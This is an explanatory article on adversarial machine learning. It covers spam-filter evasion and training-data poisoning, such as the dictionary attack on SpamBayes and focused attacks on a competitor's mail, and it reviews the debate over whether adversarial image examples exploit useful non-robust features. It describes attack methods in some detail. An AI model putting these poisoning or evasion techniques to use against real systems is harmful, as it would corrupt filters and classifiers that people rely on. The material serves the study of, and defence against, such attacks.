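# Why no general defence protects systems that learn from data, and whether adversarial examples are features or bugs

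## How a system that learns from data can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Such a system learns its rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it, so anyone who can alter those examples, or the inputs that the finished system receives, can alter what it does. Senders of junk mail were already exploiting this in the early 2000s, and researchers have yet to find a general defence. They also disagree about why some of the attacks work. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues claimed that small malicious changes to an image succeed because they alter patterns that a model rightly uses for prediction, but other researchers have found changes that seem to exploit plain defects.

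### Learning a rule from examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter is a classifier: an email goes in, and "spam" or "ham" (the trade's word for legitimate mail) comes out. To build one, an engineer collects a training set, which is a pile of messages that already carry the right label, and runs a training algorithm on it. The algorithm needs some measure of how bad an answer is. That measure is the loss, a number that is small when the classifier's answer agrees with the label and large when it does not. If x₁ to xₙ are the messages, y₁ to yₙ their labels, f a candidate rule and L the loss, training looks for the f that makes the average loss

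(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

as low as it can. In the plain version of training, nothing else enters the choice. A rule that catches spam by its sales talk and a rule that catches it by a shade of red that spammers happen to like are equally good if their average losses are equal.

A spam filter that does well on old mail is useful only if new mail resembles it. Engineers therefore assume that both come from the same data distribution, which is the set of probabilities that each possible message will turn up with each label. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that essentially all data-mining algorithms assumed this distribution was independent of the classifier. Spam violates that assumption because spammers look at what the filter blocks and write something else. The programmer Paul Graham made the same point in *Better Bayesian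 Filtering* about his own filter, whose errors came partly from "a live human spammer working actively to defeat your filter".

SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, shows how little machinery a learned rule needs. It gives each word w a spam score, which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, define by message counts and which simplifies to

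P(w) = s(w) / [s(w) + h(w)]

Here s(w) is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and h(w) is the share of ham messages that do. Computing P(w) from these counts minimises a loss, because P(w) is the guess with the lowest average squared error for telling spam (1) from ham (0) by the presence of w alone, with the two classes weighted equally. SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value and combines the most informative scores into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message ham if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between.

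### Attacks on inputs

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe an attack on a system that learns from data as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender picks a learning algorithm. The attacker picks a procedure for corrupting the training data, the data that the trained model will judge, or both. Data poisoning is the corruption of training data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly after training to make the model get it wrong, and using one is an evasion attack.

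Spammers began with evasion. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) wrote that spammers could get past a word-counting filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. He was not worried, since his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. He had argued in 2002 that the words that would help a spammer are the names of the recipient's friends and the jargon of the recipient's job, which no spammer knows.

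John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, tested this for the MIT Spam Conference of 2004 and described the results in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). He first added random words to a short spam message, and the filter let through 0.04% of the resulting messages, which supported Graham's view. Graham-Cumming then gave the attacker feedback by putting a web bug in each message, a remote image that reports back to the sender when it loads. He used the record of which messages had arrived to train a second filter on the added words. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through. A spammer therefore doesn't need to know the recipient's vocabulary in advance if he can find out which messages the filter lets through.

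As Graham-Cumming himself judged, the attack was impractical, because it took thousands of messages to learn the weak spot of one mailbox, and blocking remote images stopped it. He called it "poisoning", but it works without changing the filter, so it counts as evasion in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes.

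Later attacks took less effort. Wittel and Wu reported later in 2004 that adding 50 common English words was enough to get a spam past SpamBayes, though not past a rival filter called CRM-114. Critics objected that their test messages lacked the header information that real filters rely on. In 2005 Lowd and Meek found that adding random words improved a filter's accuracy, whereas adding words more typical of legitimate email than of spam defeated it. Graham-Cumming concluded from the published work that carefully chosen words can succeed and that attacks with feedback succeed very well.

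There is a limit to how far a spammer can go in rewriting a message. Dalvi and colleagues expressed it as a price: every change to an input costs something, and the spammer makes changes only while the total stays below the gain from getting through. Nobody edits an advertisement until it no longer sells the product. Their model attacker looks for the cheapest set of changes that turns "spam" into "ham". Later work, most of it on images, usually replaces the price with a flat limit, the perturbation budget ε. This is the largest change to an input that the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance, so that the altered input x′ must satisfy

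distance(x, x′) ≤ ε

For email, the distance might be the number of words added. For images, it is often the largest change in any one pixel's brightness. A budget means little unless its distance measure is specified, since a change that is tiny by one measure can be large by another.

The standard way to search for adversarial examples within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly calculates how a slight change in each part of the input would affect the model's loss, moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and, if the step exceeds the budget, moves it back to the nearest allowed point. The method suits images because pixel values vary continuously, and it needs access to the model's inner workings. Graham-Cumming had neither continuous inputs nor that access, so his search for the same kind of weakness was slower. It took 10,000 messages,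 and he could see only whether each one was delivered.

### Attacks on training data

Poisoning changes the filter itself. Nelson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, assumed that an organisation regularly retrains SpamBayes on everyone's incoming mail. They restricted the attacker, who could write any message body but not the headers, and whose messages all entered the training set labelled "spam". The attack seems odd at first because that label is correct.

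In what Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack, each spam message contains an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. Training on these messages raises the spam score of every word in the dictionary, including the words that make up legitimate mail. In a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, a word that occurs in ten ham messages and no spam has a raw score of 0. Adding 101 attack messages puts the word in 101 of 5,101 spam messages (1.98%) but still in only 10 of 5,000 ham messages (0.2%), so the formula above gives 1.98 / (1.98 + 0.2), or about 0.91. The score of a common word that occurs in 450 ham messages and 50 spam messages rises much less, from 0.10 to about 0.25. Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for the attacker, because the scores of rare words change fastest but rare words are the least likely to appear in the mail that the attacker wants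 to block.

In the experiments, those 101 messages, 1% of the training set, made the filter useless to most people. A list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups did more harm than the dictionary because it included slang and misspellings that people use. Nelson and colleagues also tried a focused attack, which a contractor might use to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a client. The attacker sends spam full of words that the bid will probably contain. Sending 300 such messages and guessing only 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

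The dictionary attack was larger than the figure of 1% suggests, because its messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original training data. Researchers measure a poisoning attack by η, the fraction of the training data that the attacker controls. For this attack, η is tiny if one counts messages but very large if one counts words.

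Other poisoning attacks on spam filters have been much weaker. Graham-Cumming flooded a filter with spam messages whose bodies each held a single random eight-letter word, so that every genuine spam word became a smaller part of the filter's records. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, and the attack relied on the filter retraining itself on its own classifications. Access to the training data gives an attacker some influence, but how much depends on the learning algorithm and on what the attacker knows.

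### The contrast with ordinary software faults

Suppose a mail program's specification requires it to accept attachments of up to 25 megabytes, but the program crashes at 20. A programmer can fix this fault by finding and correcting the lines that cause it.

A spam filter that delivers a spam message because it contains the right innocent words has not departed from any specification. The code computed the scores as its designers intended. The fault is in the rule learned from the data, and no document states which messages that rule should block. The engineers' purpose is roughly to "stop the mail that people don't want", but they used learning because they could not write that purpose down in a form that a computer could check. The labelled examples are the nearest thing the filter has to a specification, and outsiders wrote many of them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum,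 Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) contrasts traditional security, which keeps strangers out with firewalls and passwords, with the making of datasets, which often relies on anonymous and unverified sources on the web. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, describes Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was supposed to learn language from its users and learned offensive statements from them.

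The contrast is not absolute, because learning systems also contain ordinary bugs, and an engineer can write partial specifications for a learned rule, such as "adding any ten words must not change the verdict". Some repairs work. Blocking remote images stopped Graham-Cumming's attack by cutting off the attacker's feedback, but it left the filter's rule unchanged. Retraining changes the rule itself. Lowd and Meek found that it restored their filter even when the new training data included attack messages, but retraining also makes the dictionary attack possible.

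### The general argument

Behind these cases lies an argument that does not depend on spam or on any one algorithm. In outline:

1. A system that learns must act on patterns in data. If it ignored them it would have learned nothing.
2. People other than its builders influence that data. They write some of the examples it trains on, or the inputs it later judges, or both.
3. Nothing in the data itself marks a pattern as legitimate. If a word occurs in 101 spam messages, the count is 101 whether the senders wanted to sell something or to ruin the filter.
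4. So the data alone cannot tell a learner which patterns to trust. Whatever separates the honest ones from the planted ones has to come from outside, as an assumption about the attacker or about the source of the data.

The third step most needs scrutiny. A message containing a whole dictionary gives itself away to anyone who knows that people don't write such messages. That is a good assumption about honest mail, but the filter cannot learn it from the word counts. Nelson and colleagues also thought that an attacker could adjust the messages to get past checks on length or on the mix of words. The second step applies more to some systems than to others. If a company trains its filter on a small archive that trusted staff have read, outsiders can attack it only through the messages it classifies. Few builders of large systems have that option. NIST noted in 2024 that training datasets are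 far too large for people to monitor and filter successfully.

The argument also doesn't show how much effort an attack takes or how much damage it does. It gives a reason to expect that some attack exists, but that attack might require 341,700 emails and achieve very little. Quantifying the damage takes mathematics, and some theorems limit how much error an attacker can cause by corrupting a given share of the data.

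### What general prevention would mean

A defence provides general prevention if it guarantees that a system under attack will stay nearly as accurate as a well-trained system that is not under attack. The guarantee must hold for every data distribution and every attacker within stated limits, without further assumptions. The limits may apply to the change to each input (ε), the corrupted share of the training data (η), or both. The comparison with a well-trained system excludes trivial defences, such as a spam filter that delivers every message, which is immune to all attacks but blocks no spam.

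A defence that works for every data distribution and every attacker can't rely on honest mail looking a certain way, or on the attacker being ignorant or short of computing power. Protection is much easier to get under stated assumptions. For example, blocking remote images protects a filter from Graham-Cumming's attack, provided that the spammer has no other way of learning what got through, such as a non-delivery notice. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction, but the proof doesn't cover attacks outside that budget.

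NIST announced the 2024 edition of its taxonomy with the warning that "no foolproof method exists as yet" for protecting AI from misdirection. That warning describes current methods, so a new invention could overturn it. Vassilev and colleagues go further in the 2025 edition, writing that some theoretical results imply that fully robust systems may be mathematically impossible "without additional assumptions". They add that the widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, meaning proofs that hold however much computing power the attacker has.

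A defender can do a good deal by making assumptions about the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues built a spam filter that calculates how a spammer would best disguise each message and adjusts for it. In their experiments, it could do far better than a filter trained in the ordinary way. Their analysis assumes that the defender and the spammer know each other's costs and gains. They conceded that this is unlikely in practice, though each side can probably make a rough guess.

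## The claim that adversarial examples are features

A spammer can get an advertisement past a filter by padding it with innocent words. This exploits an accurate pattern the filter has learned, since those words are more common in legitimate mail. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples for images work in much the same way. They argue that an image classifier learns many patterns that people cannot see but that help it label new photographs correctly, and that the attacker alters those patterns. They call the weakness "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data".

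Their classifiers are neural networks, which turn the brightness values of an image into a label through many layers of simple arithmetic, using weights that training adjusts. One network labels 95% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but an attacker can make it mislabel all of them by changing the brightness values by an average of about 1% of their range. The altered photographs look the same to a person.

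### Accidents or useful patterns

Most earlier explanations treated this fragility as an accident of statistics or geometry. The simplest is overfitting. A finite training set contains coincidences, and a network that learns one will make odd mistakes wherever it recurs. Researchers had also blamed the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that linearity was enough, because small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. A small colour image consists of 3,072 brightness values. If every weight in a weighted sum of them has size 1, shifting each value up or down by 0.01 at random typically changes the sum by about 0.55, because most of the shifts cancel out. An attacker who chooses the direction of each shift to match the sign of its weight changes the sum by about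 31.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proposed a geometric explanation instead in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. For a simple artificial dataset with many dimensions, they proved a bound that relates a classifier's error rate to the average distance between an input and the nearest mistake. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suggested that the problem was a shortage of training examples. In their model, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn one that also withstands attack grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

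Ilyas and colleagues find these explanations incomplete. Several groups have trained fairly robust classifiers for ordinary photographs, which would be impossible if geometry ruled out robust ones. Less linear networks aren't more robust, though they should be if linearity were the whole cause. Ilyas and colleagues accept Schmidt's result, but as a consequence of their own account, because a learner that has to discard fragile patterns gets less information from each example and so needs more examples.

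The disagreement affects what would fix the vulnerability. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same team describes two "worlds". In World 1, a network gives weight to patterns that are worthless for classifying natural images, and attackers exploit them. Better training would solve the problem. In World 2, the patterns are useful, so even a network with no defects would be vulnerable unless something stopped it from using them. The team does not claim that every adversarial example belongs to World 2. Later work, including *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), separates examples that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained model.

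### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. The furriness of an image is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of pixel values with no meaning to people. They shift and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution, so that changing its units doesn't make it look more important. To keep the formulas simple, they use only two labels, y = +1 and y = −1.

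A feature f is ρ-useful, for some number ρ above 0, if

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ

The product y × f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so a high average means the feature tends to be high for one class and low for the other. The average covers the whole data distribution, not only the training set. A pattern that appears only by coincidence in the training images is therefore not a useful feature, however much a network relies on it.

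Now let an attacker change each input by any amount δ within the perturbation budget. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

average of [the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) that the attacker can reach] ≥ γ

The attacker chooses a separate δ for every input, and the second inequality requires the feature to still agree with the label on average. A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0, but it fails the second inequality for every γ of 0 or more. It predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but after the attack it points to the wrong label on average.

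"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concedes that these definitions are looser than the idea behind them. Adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one can produce a sum that counts as useful and non-robust, although an attacker would only be disturbing the useless part.

In this framework, a classifier adds a constant to a weighted sum of the features and outputs the sign of the total. Ordinary training rewards only agreement between this total and the labels, so a non-robust feature gets as much weight as a robust one that predicts equally well. In adversarial training, an attacker alters the inputs during training, so weight on a non-robust feature raises the loss.

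*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) illustrates what such features might look like by modelling an image as a set of patches. A few patches contain something large that people recognise, such as a cat's ears or an elephant's trunk. Most of the others look like noise to a person but hold faint traces of the animal's texture.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs (+1) from cats (−1) using two measurements, snout length and fur grain. Both follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) and vary independently. On a suitable scale, snout length averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups overlap a good deal. Grain averages only 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, but its standard deviation is 0.05, which makes it a faint but very dependable signal. After the scaling that the definitions require,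 the usefulness ρ is 0.71 for snout length and 0.89 for grain.

The most accurate linear rule weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 / 1² = 1 for snout length and 0.1 / 0.05² = 40 for grain:

score = snout length + 40 × grain

A dog's score averages 1 + 4 = 5, with a standard deviation of √(1 + 4), or about 2.24. The rule answers "dog" when the score is above 0. The average is about 2.24 standard deviations above 0, so the rule is right about 98.7% of the time for dogs and, by symmetry, for cats.

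Now suppose an attacker can change the features by up to 0.2 in ℓ2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). To lower a dog's score as far as possible, the attacker puts almost all of the change into grain, where each unit counts 40 times as much. This takes about 8 points off the score, so the average for dogs drops from 5 to −3 and the rule's accuracy drops to about 9%. That is far worse than tossing a coin, because grain now strongly indicates the wrong animal. Grain's usefulness has fallen from 0.89 to −0.89, whereas a change of the same size to snout length only reduces that feature's usefulness from 0.71 to 0.57.

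A rule that uses only snout length is right about 84% of the time, and the attack lowers this to 79%. It is less accurate than the other rule without the attack, but more accurate with it.

The weights (1, 40) in this example come from the true distribution rather than a sample, so they do not reflect overfitting and more data would not change them. High-dimensional geometry cannot explain the vulnerability either, because the example has only two dimensions.

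### The data's geometry and the attacker's distance

Ilyas and colleagues study the same kind of problem with any number of measurements. A shift of 0.2 in grain is four standard deviations, enough to give a typical dog the grain of a typical cat, while a shift of 0.2 in snout length is a fifth of a standard deviation. The fitted model measures distance in units of the data's own spread (the Mahalanobis distance), but the attacker's budget counts both shifts as 0.2.

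Their first theorem ties vulnerability to this mismatch. It concerns an attacker who pays a price C for the size of the change instead of facing a fixed limit. If σ₁ to σ_d are the variances of the d measurements, the attack raises the average loss by

(1 + 1/(Cσ₁ − 1))² + … + (1 + 1/(Cσ_d − 1))² − d

For the dogs and cats, the variances are 1 and 0.0025, and the formula applies when C is above 400. With C = 500, the increase is about 24, and nearly all of it comes from grain. If the same total variance were split equally between the two measurements, the increase would be about 0.016. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, an equal split always gives the smallest increase. Vulnerability is lowest when the data spread evenly in all directions, because the ℓ2 distance also treats all directions alike.

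The loss in this theorem measures how improbable the altered dog is as a dog, not how often the classifier is wrong. The formula doesn't include the gap between the average dog and the average cat, so a measurement with a tiny variance would add to the loss even if it were useless for telling the classes apart. The theorem therefore captures the mismatch of distances but not the usefulness of the fragile feature, which has to come from the data, as it does with grain.

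A further theorem describes the effect of adversarial training when the attacker's budget is small. The learned means stay correct, but the learned variance of each measurement becomes

σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4)

where σ is the true variance and λ is a number that shrinks as the budget grows. This inflates small variances the most in proportion. With λ = 25, snout length goes from 1 to about 1.08 and grain from 0.0025 to about 0.051, some twenty times its true value. The weights change from (1, 40) to about (0.93, 1.95). That rule is right 89% of the time on ordinary animals and 77% of the time under the attack with a budget of 0.2, so it still makes some use of grain.

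The training also turns the rule towards the real difference between the classes. The weights (1, 40) are at about 83 degrees to the line joining the average cat to the average dog, and the new weights are at about 59 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for the worst-case position of the class averages. They offer it as an explanation of why maps of the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer look more meaningful to people after adversarial training, which researchers had already observed.

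Accuracy and robustness need not conflict in every problem. For at least one distribution, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one instead. Results on Gaussian data can also fail to carry over to real images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a linear classifier for such data can reach perfect test accuracy even after an attacker of unlimited strength has altered its training inputs, and that nothing similar happens with photographs, so the case for useful non-robust features in real images has to rest on experiments with real images.

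### Removing fragile features from a training set

Ilyas and colleagues used two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 contains images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as dogs, frogs and trucks. Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs from ImageNet, sorted into nine groups of animals.

Their first experiment tests whether changing only the data can make ordinary training produce a robust network. Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so the researchers used an adversarially trained network to select which features to keep. The last layer before the network's answer contains a list of numbers, which are the features it uses. For each training image, say of a frog, the researchers picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until the network's list for it nearly matched the list for the frog. They labelled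 the result "frog". Because the starting image was random, any features left over from it had no systematic link to the label. The researchers then trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way.

As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with an ordinary network as the selector. The images in this non-robust dataset look more like the random starting image than like a frog. The table gives each resulting network's accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs and its robust accuracy, which is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker alters each photograph within the ℓ2 budget ε.

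| Training images and method | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robustified images, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust counterpart, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Depending on the images, the same training method produced either a network that an attacker could almost always fool or one that withstood 48% of attacks at ε = 0.25. The 48% figure held against stronger attacks, including searches of up to 2,500 steps. Results were also similar when the new network had a different architecture (arrangement of layers) from the selector, so the images were not simply encoding the selector's weights. Because ordinary training on the robustified images produced a fairly robust network, Engstrom and colleagues conclude that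 no ingredient of ordinary training is enough to cause fragility regardless of the data.

Training on the robustified images produces less robustness than adversarial training on the originals, which reaches 82.5% at the same budget. Ilyas and colleagues traced part of the shortfall by attacking the new network on different sets of images. Under attack, it correctly classified 77% of the robustified images it had trained on, 62% of robustified images it had not seen, and 48% of ordinary photographs. The method is also not a shortcut to robustness, because getting the selector requires adversarial training first.

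### Learning from wrong labels

The experiment above shows that removing some features makes a network sturdier. It doesn't show that the fragile features are any use by themselves. To test that, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which nearly all the labels look wrong to a person:

1. Train a network on the original photographs in the ordinary way.
2. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a target label for it.
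3. Run projected gradient descent for 100 steps, this time to lower the network's loss on the target label, and keep the change within the budget (0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet).
4. File the altered photograph under the target label. It still looks like a dog, but its label may now be "frog".
5. Train a new network on the altered photographs alone, and test it on untouched photographs with their true labels.

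They chose the targets in two ways. In the random-target set, each photograph gets a random label. In the fixed-target set, every class gets the label of the next class in the list, so in CIFAR-10 all dogs are labelled "frog" and all frogs are labelled "horse". The test accuracies were as follows.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
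| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A network whose training images labelled "frog" all looked like dogs could still recognise many real frogs.

If adversarial examples were purely accidental, this should not happen. Suppose the original network puts a large weight on a pattern that has nothing to do with frogs in natural photographs. An attacker can add the pattern to a photograph of a dog and make the network answer "frog". A new network trained on many such dogs labelled "frog" will learn that the pattern means "frog", but that will not help it recognise real frogs. A network that does score well on real photographs must have learned something from the perturbations that real photographs also contain.

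This reasoning has a gap for the random-target set, which Engstrom and colleagues illustrate with one robust feature whose value is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 cannot change its sign. The random labels are initially uncorrelated with the feature, but the attack creates a slight correlation. For a cat, the value rises to 1.1 if the target is "cat" and falls to 0.9 if it is "dog". For a dog, the values become −0.9 and −1.1 respectively. The average is now 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for images labelled "dog", so the robust feature slightly predicts the label, and the new network might learn from it rather than from any fragile feature.

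Fixed targets close the gap because every cat now has the label "dog" and a value of 0.9, and every dog has the label "cat" and a value of −0.9. Robust features are therefore strongly associated with the wrong labels, so a network that relied on them would get real photographs wrong. The same reasoning deals with the loophole in the definitions. If attacks disturbed only a useless part of a feature, its useful part would still be paired with the wrong label, and the new network would fail the test. The fixed-target figure of 43.7% is lower than 63.3% but is better evidence, because the network reached it even though robust features pulled it towards wrong answers.

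Ilyas and colleagues also measured this pull. They tested the fixed-target network on CIFAR-10 photographs whose labels they had shifted in the same way, so that dogs were labelled "frog". The network gave the shifted label for 16.2% of photographs and the true label for 43.7%. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the new network gave the shifted label for 65.5% and the true label for 5.8%. Perturbations from a robust network contained little that predicts the target label, and the new network learned to label images that look like dogs as "frog".

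With random targets, the set made by the robust network gave 25.2% accuracy, well below 63.3% but above chance, as one would expect if some robust features leak into the labels.

The Restricted ImageNet figures need a different check, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in that collection. If the test photographs follow these proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%, not far below the 64.4% for fixed targets. But training on the fixed-target set shouldn't push a network towards that answer, because all the dogs in the set are given another label. For CIFAR-10, the authors also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, to rule out that years of tuning had fitted their methods to one test set. Networks trained with random targets scored 55%, and those trained with fixed targets scored 44%.

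Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of images, including tissue samples and chest X-rays. Networks trained only on mislabelled images reached 59.2% accuracy on the tissue samples, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on the pneumonia X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers did not use fixed targets, so leakage from robust features could account for part of this accuracy.

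*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) gave the first theoretical account of how a new network can learn from such faint changes. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) extends that account to any data distribution, for very wide two-layer networks. The core idea can be seen in a linear classifier, whose weights are built up in training by adding the training images of one class and subtracting those of the other. An attacker who changes an image in the most effective direction therefore adds a faint copy of that sum to it. A single perturbation looks like noise but contains a trace of the whole training set, and a network that trains on thousands of such perturbations can recover the sum.

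For wide two-layer networks, Kumano and colleagues prove that the new network gives the same answer as the original one on any input that meets three conditions, which mostly require the input to lie far from the boundary between the classes. The theorem explains how perturbations carry what the original network learned, but the two networks may agree on a wrong answer. Only accuracy on test photographs can show whether what they learned is useful, and by 2024 networks trained entirely on mislabelled images had reached 77% on CIFAR-10.

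### How much the fragile features help

If non-robust features are useful, a network that does without them should be less accurate. On the medical images, adversarial training, which discourages their use, lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points. On the tissue samples, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. But when Mouton and colleagues blurred the test images, added noise or changed their contrast, the adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate and the standard one 24.9%. A feature's usefulness is an average over one data distribution, so it can disappear when the distribution changes, even without an attacker.

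Even within a single distribution, a feature that helps on average can mislead on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 10.0% of them, and the reverse was true on 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's errors on that 4.3% to non-robust patterns that point to the wrong label. When they removed the finest detail from those photographs, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right.

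This evidence is weaker than it looks. Any two networks disagree on some photographs, and the researchers had picked ones that the ordinary network got wrong, so its score started at zero and any disturbance could only raise it. They also moved the fine detail onto other photographs, and the network gave those the same wrong label in just 0.17% of cases. The detail's effect depended on the photograph around it, so these errors don't come from standalone patterns that an attacker could paste anywhere.

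### Why attacks transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools a separately trained network, even one with a different architecture and different training images. This is called transfer, and it lets an attacker who cannot inspect a system practise on a substitute. Transfer would be hard to explain if adversarial examples exploited accidents of one training run. Ilyas and colleagues argue that useful non-robust features belong to the data distribution, so networks that learn from the same distribution are likely to pick up similar ones, and a perturbation that flips a feature for one network flips it for the others.

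They tested a consequence of this idea with five architectures. They made a fixed-target training set with a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and trained each architecture on it. Each architecture's test accuracy shows how well it learns the features that the ResNet-50 uses. They then trained the same architectures on ordinary photographs and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them. The architectures that had learned more from the fixed-target set were fooled more often. The pattern held when the researchers counted only cases in which the fooled network gave the attacker's chosen label. When a critic constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that networks also fail to learn from those examples, which fits the trend.

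The result is a correlation across only five architectures, and networks with similar designs might share weaknesses for reasons unrelated to useful features. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) provides some independent support. Perturbations of the input image transferred well between image classifiers, but perturbations of a network's internal values hardly transferred. We would expect this if the networks use the same patterns in the images but encode them differently.

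Other findings fit this claim less well. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), adversarial examples from a simple attack transferred poorly between ordinary classifiers, which had almost no overlap in the parts of the input they were sensitive to. Transfer was stronger between adversarially trained classifiers, even those with different architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also reports that adversarial examples made for adversarially trained networks transfer widely, and suggests that they disrupt meaningful parts of an object that many networks rely on. Both findings are consistent with shared features causing transfer, but they count against the more specific claim that the shared features are mainly non-robust, since adversarial training is supposed to remove non-robust features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*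 (2025) instead attributes transfer to similarities in how networks pack many features into few dimensions.

### Human similarity and human explanations

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". People judge two photographs to be alike when their pixels differ only slightly, and they limit the attacker to changes of that size. Nothing in the training data expresses that judgement. Training on labelled photographs does not favour an ear over an invisible texture that predicts the label equally well. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay, describes training as "too smart" and not "too dumb", because the network correctly solved the problem its builders set, which was not quite the one they had in mind.

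Builders who want a network to share the human sense of similarity must therefore put that sense into the training. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" presents adversarial training as one way to do this. Adversarial training restricts the features a network may rely on, and the perturbation budget determines how far that restriction outweighs the evidence in the data.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also find a mismatch with human perception, but a far larger one. They estimated the number of dimensions spanned by all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class by the same measure. A set that fills so much of the space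 passes close to every image, so a small change can move any image into it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, but even the most robust networks had sets of around 250 dimensions.

Most of the images in these sets look like noise to people and are nothing like the photographs in the data distribution. The definitions of usefulness average over that distribution, so they have little bearing on how a network classifies such images. A network could rely only on useful features and still classify a great many noise images as cats. The geometric account therefore covers behaviour that the theory of useful features leaves open, though the link with robustness is again a correlation.

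If Ilyas and colleagues are right that a network's answer depends partly on patterns nobody can see, an explanation that mentions only ears and tails is incomplete. Some methods adjust a network's explanations until they look sensible, but they argue that this hides features the network uses. They write that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network, so the problem has to be fixed during training rather than afterwards.

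Mouton and colleagues give the example of a scan of a right kidney, with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's answer. In an adversarially trained network, these pixels lay around the kidney and stayed there when the image was altered slightly. In an ordinary network, they looked almost like random specks and moved when the image changed. A doctor could check the first map against anatomy but could do little with the second, even though ordinary networks were more accurate on unaltered images. Mouton and colleagues leave open which kind of network clinicians would prefer.

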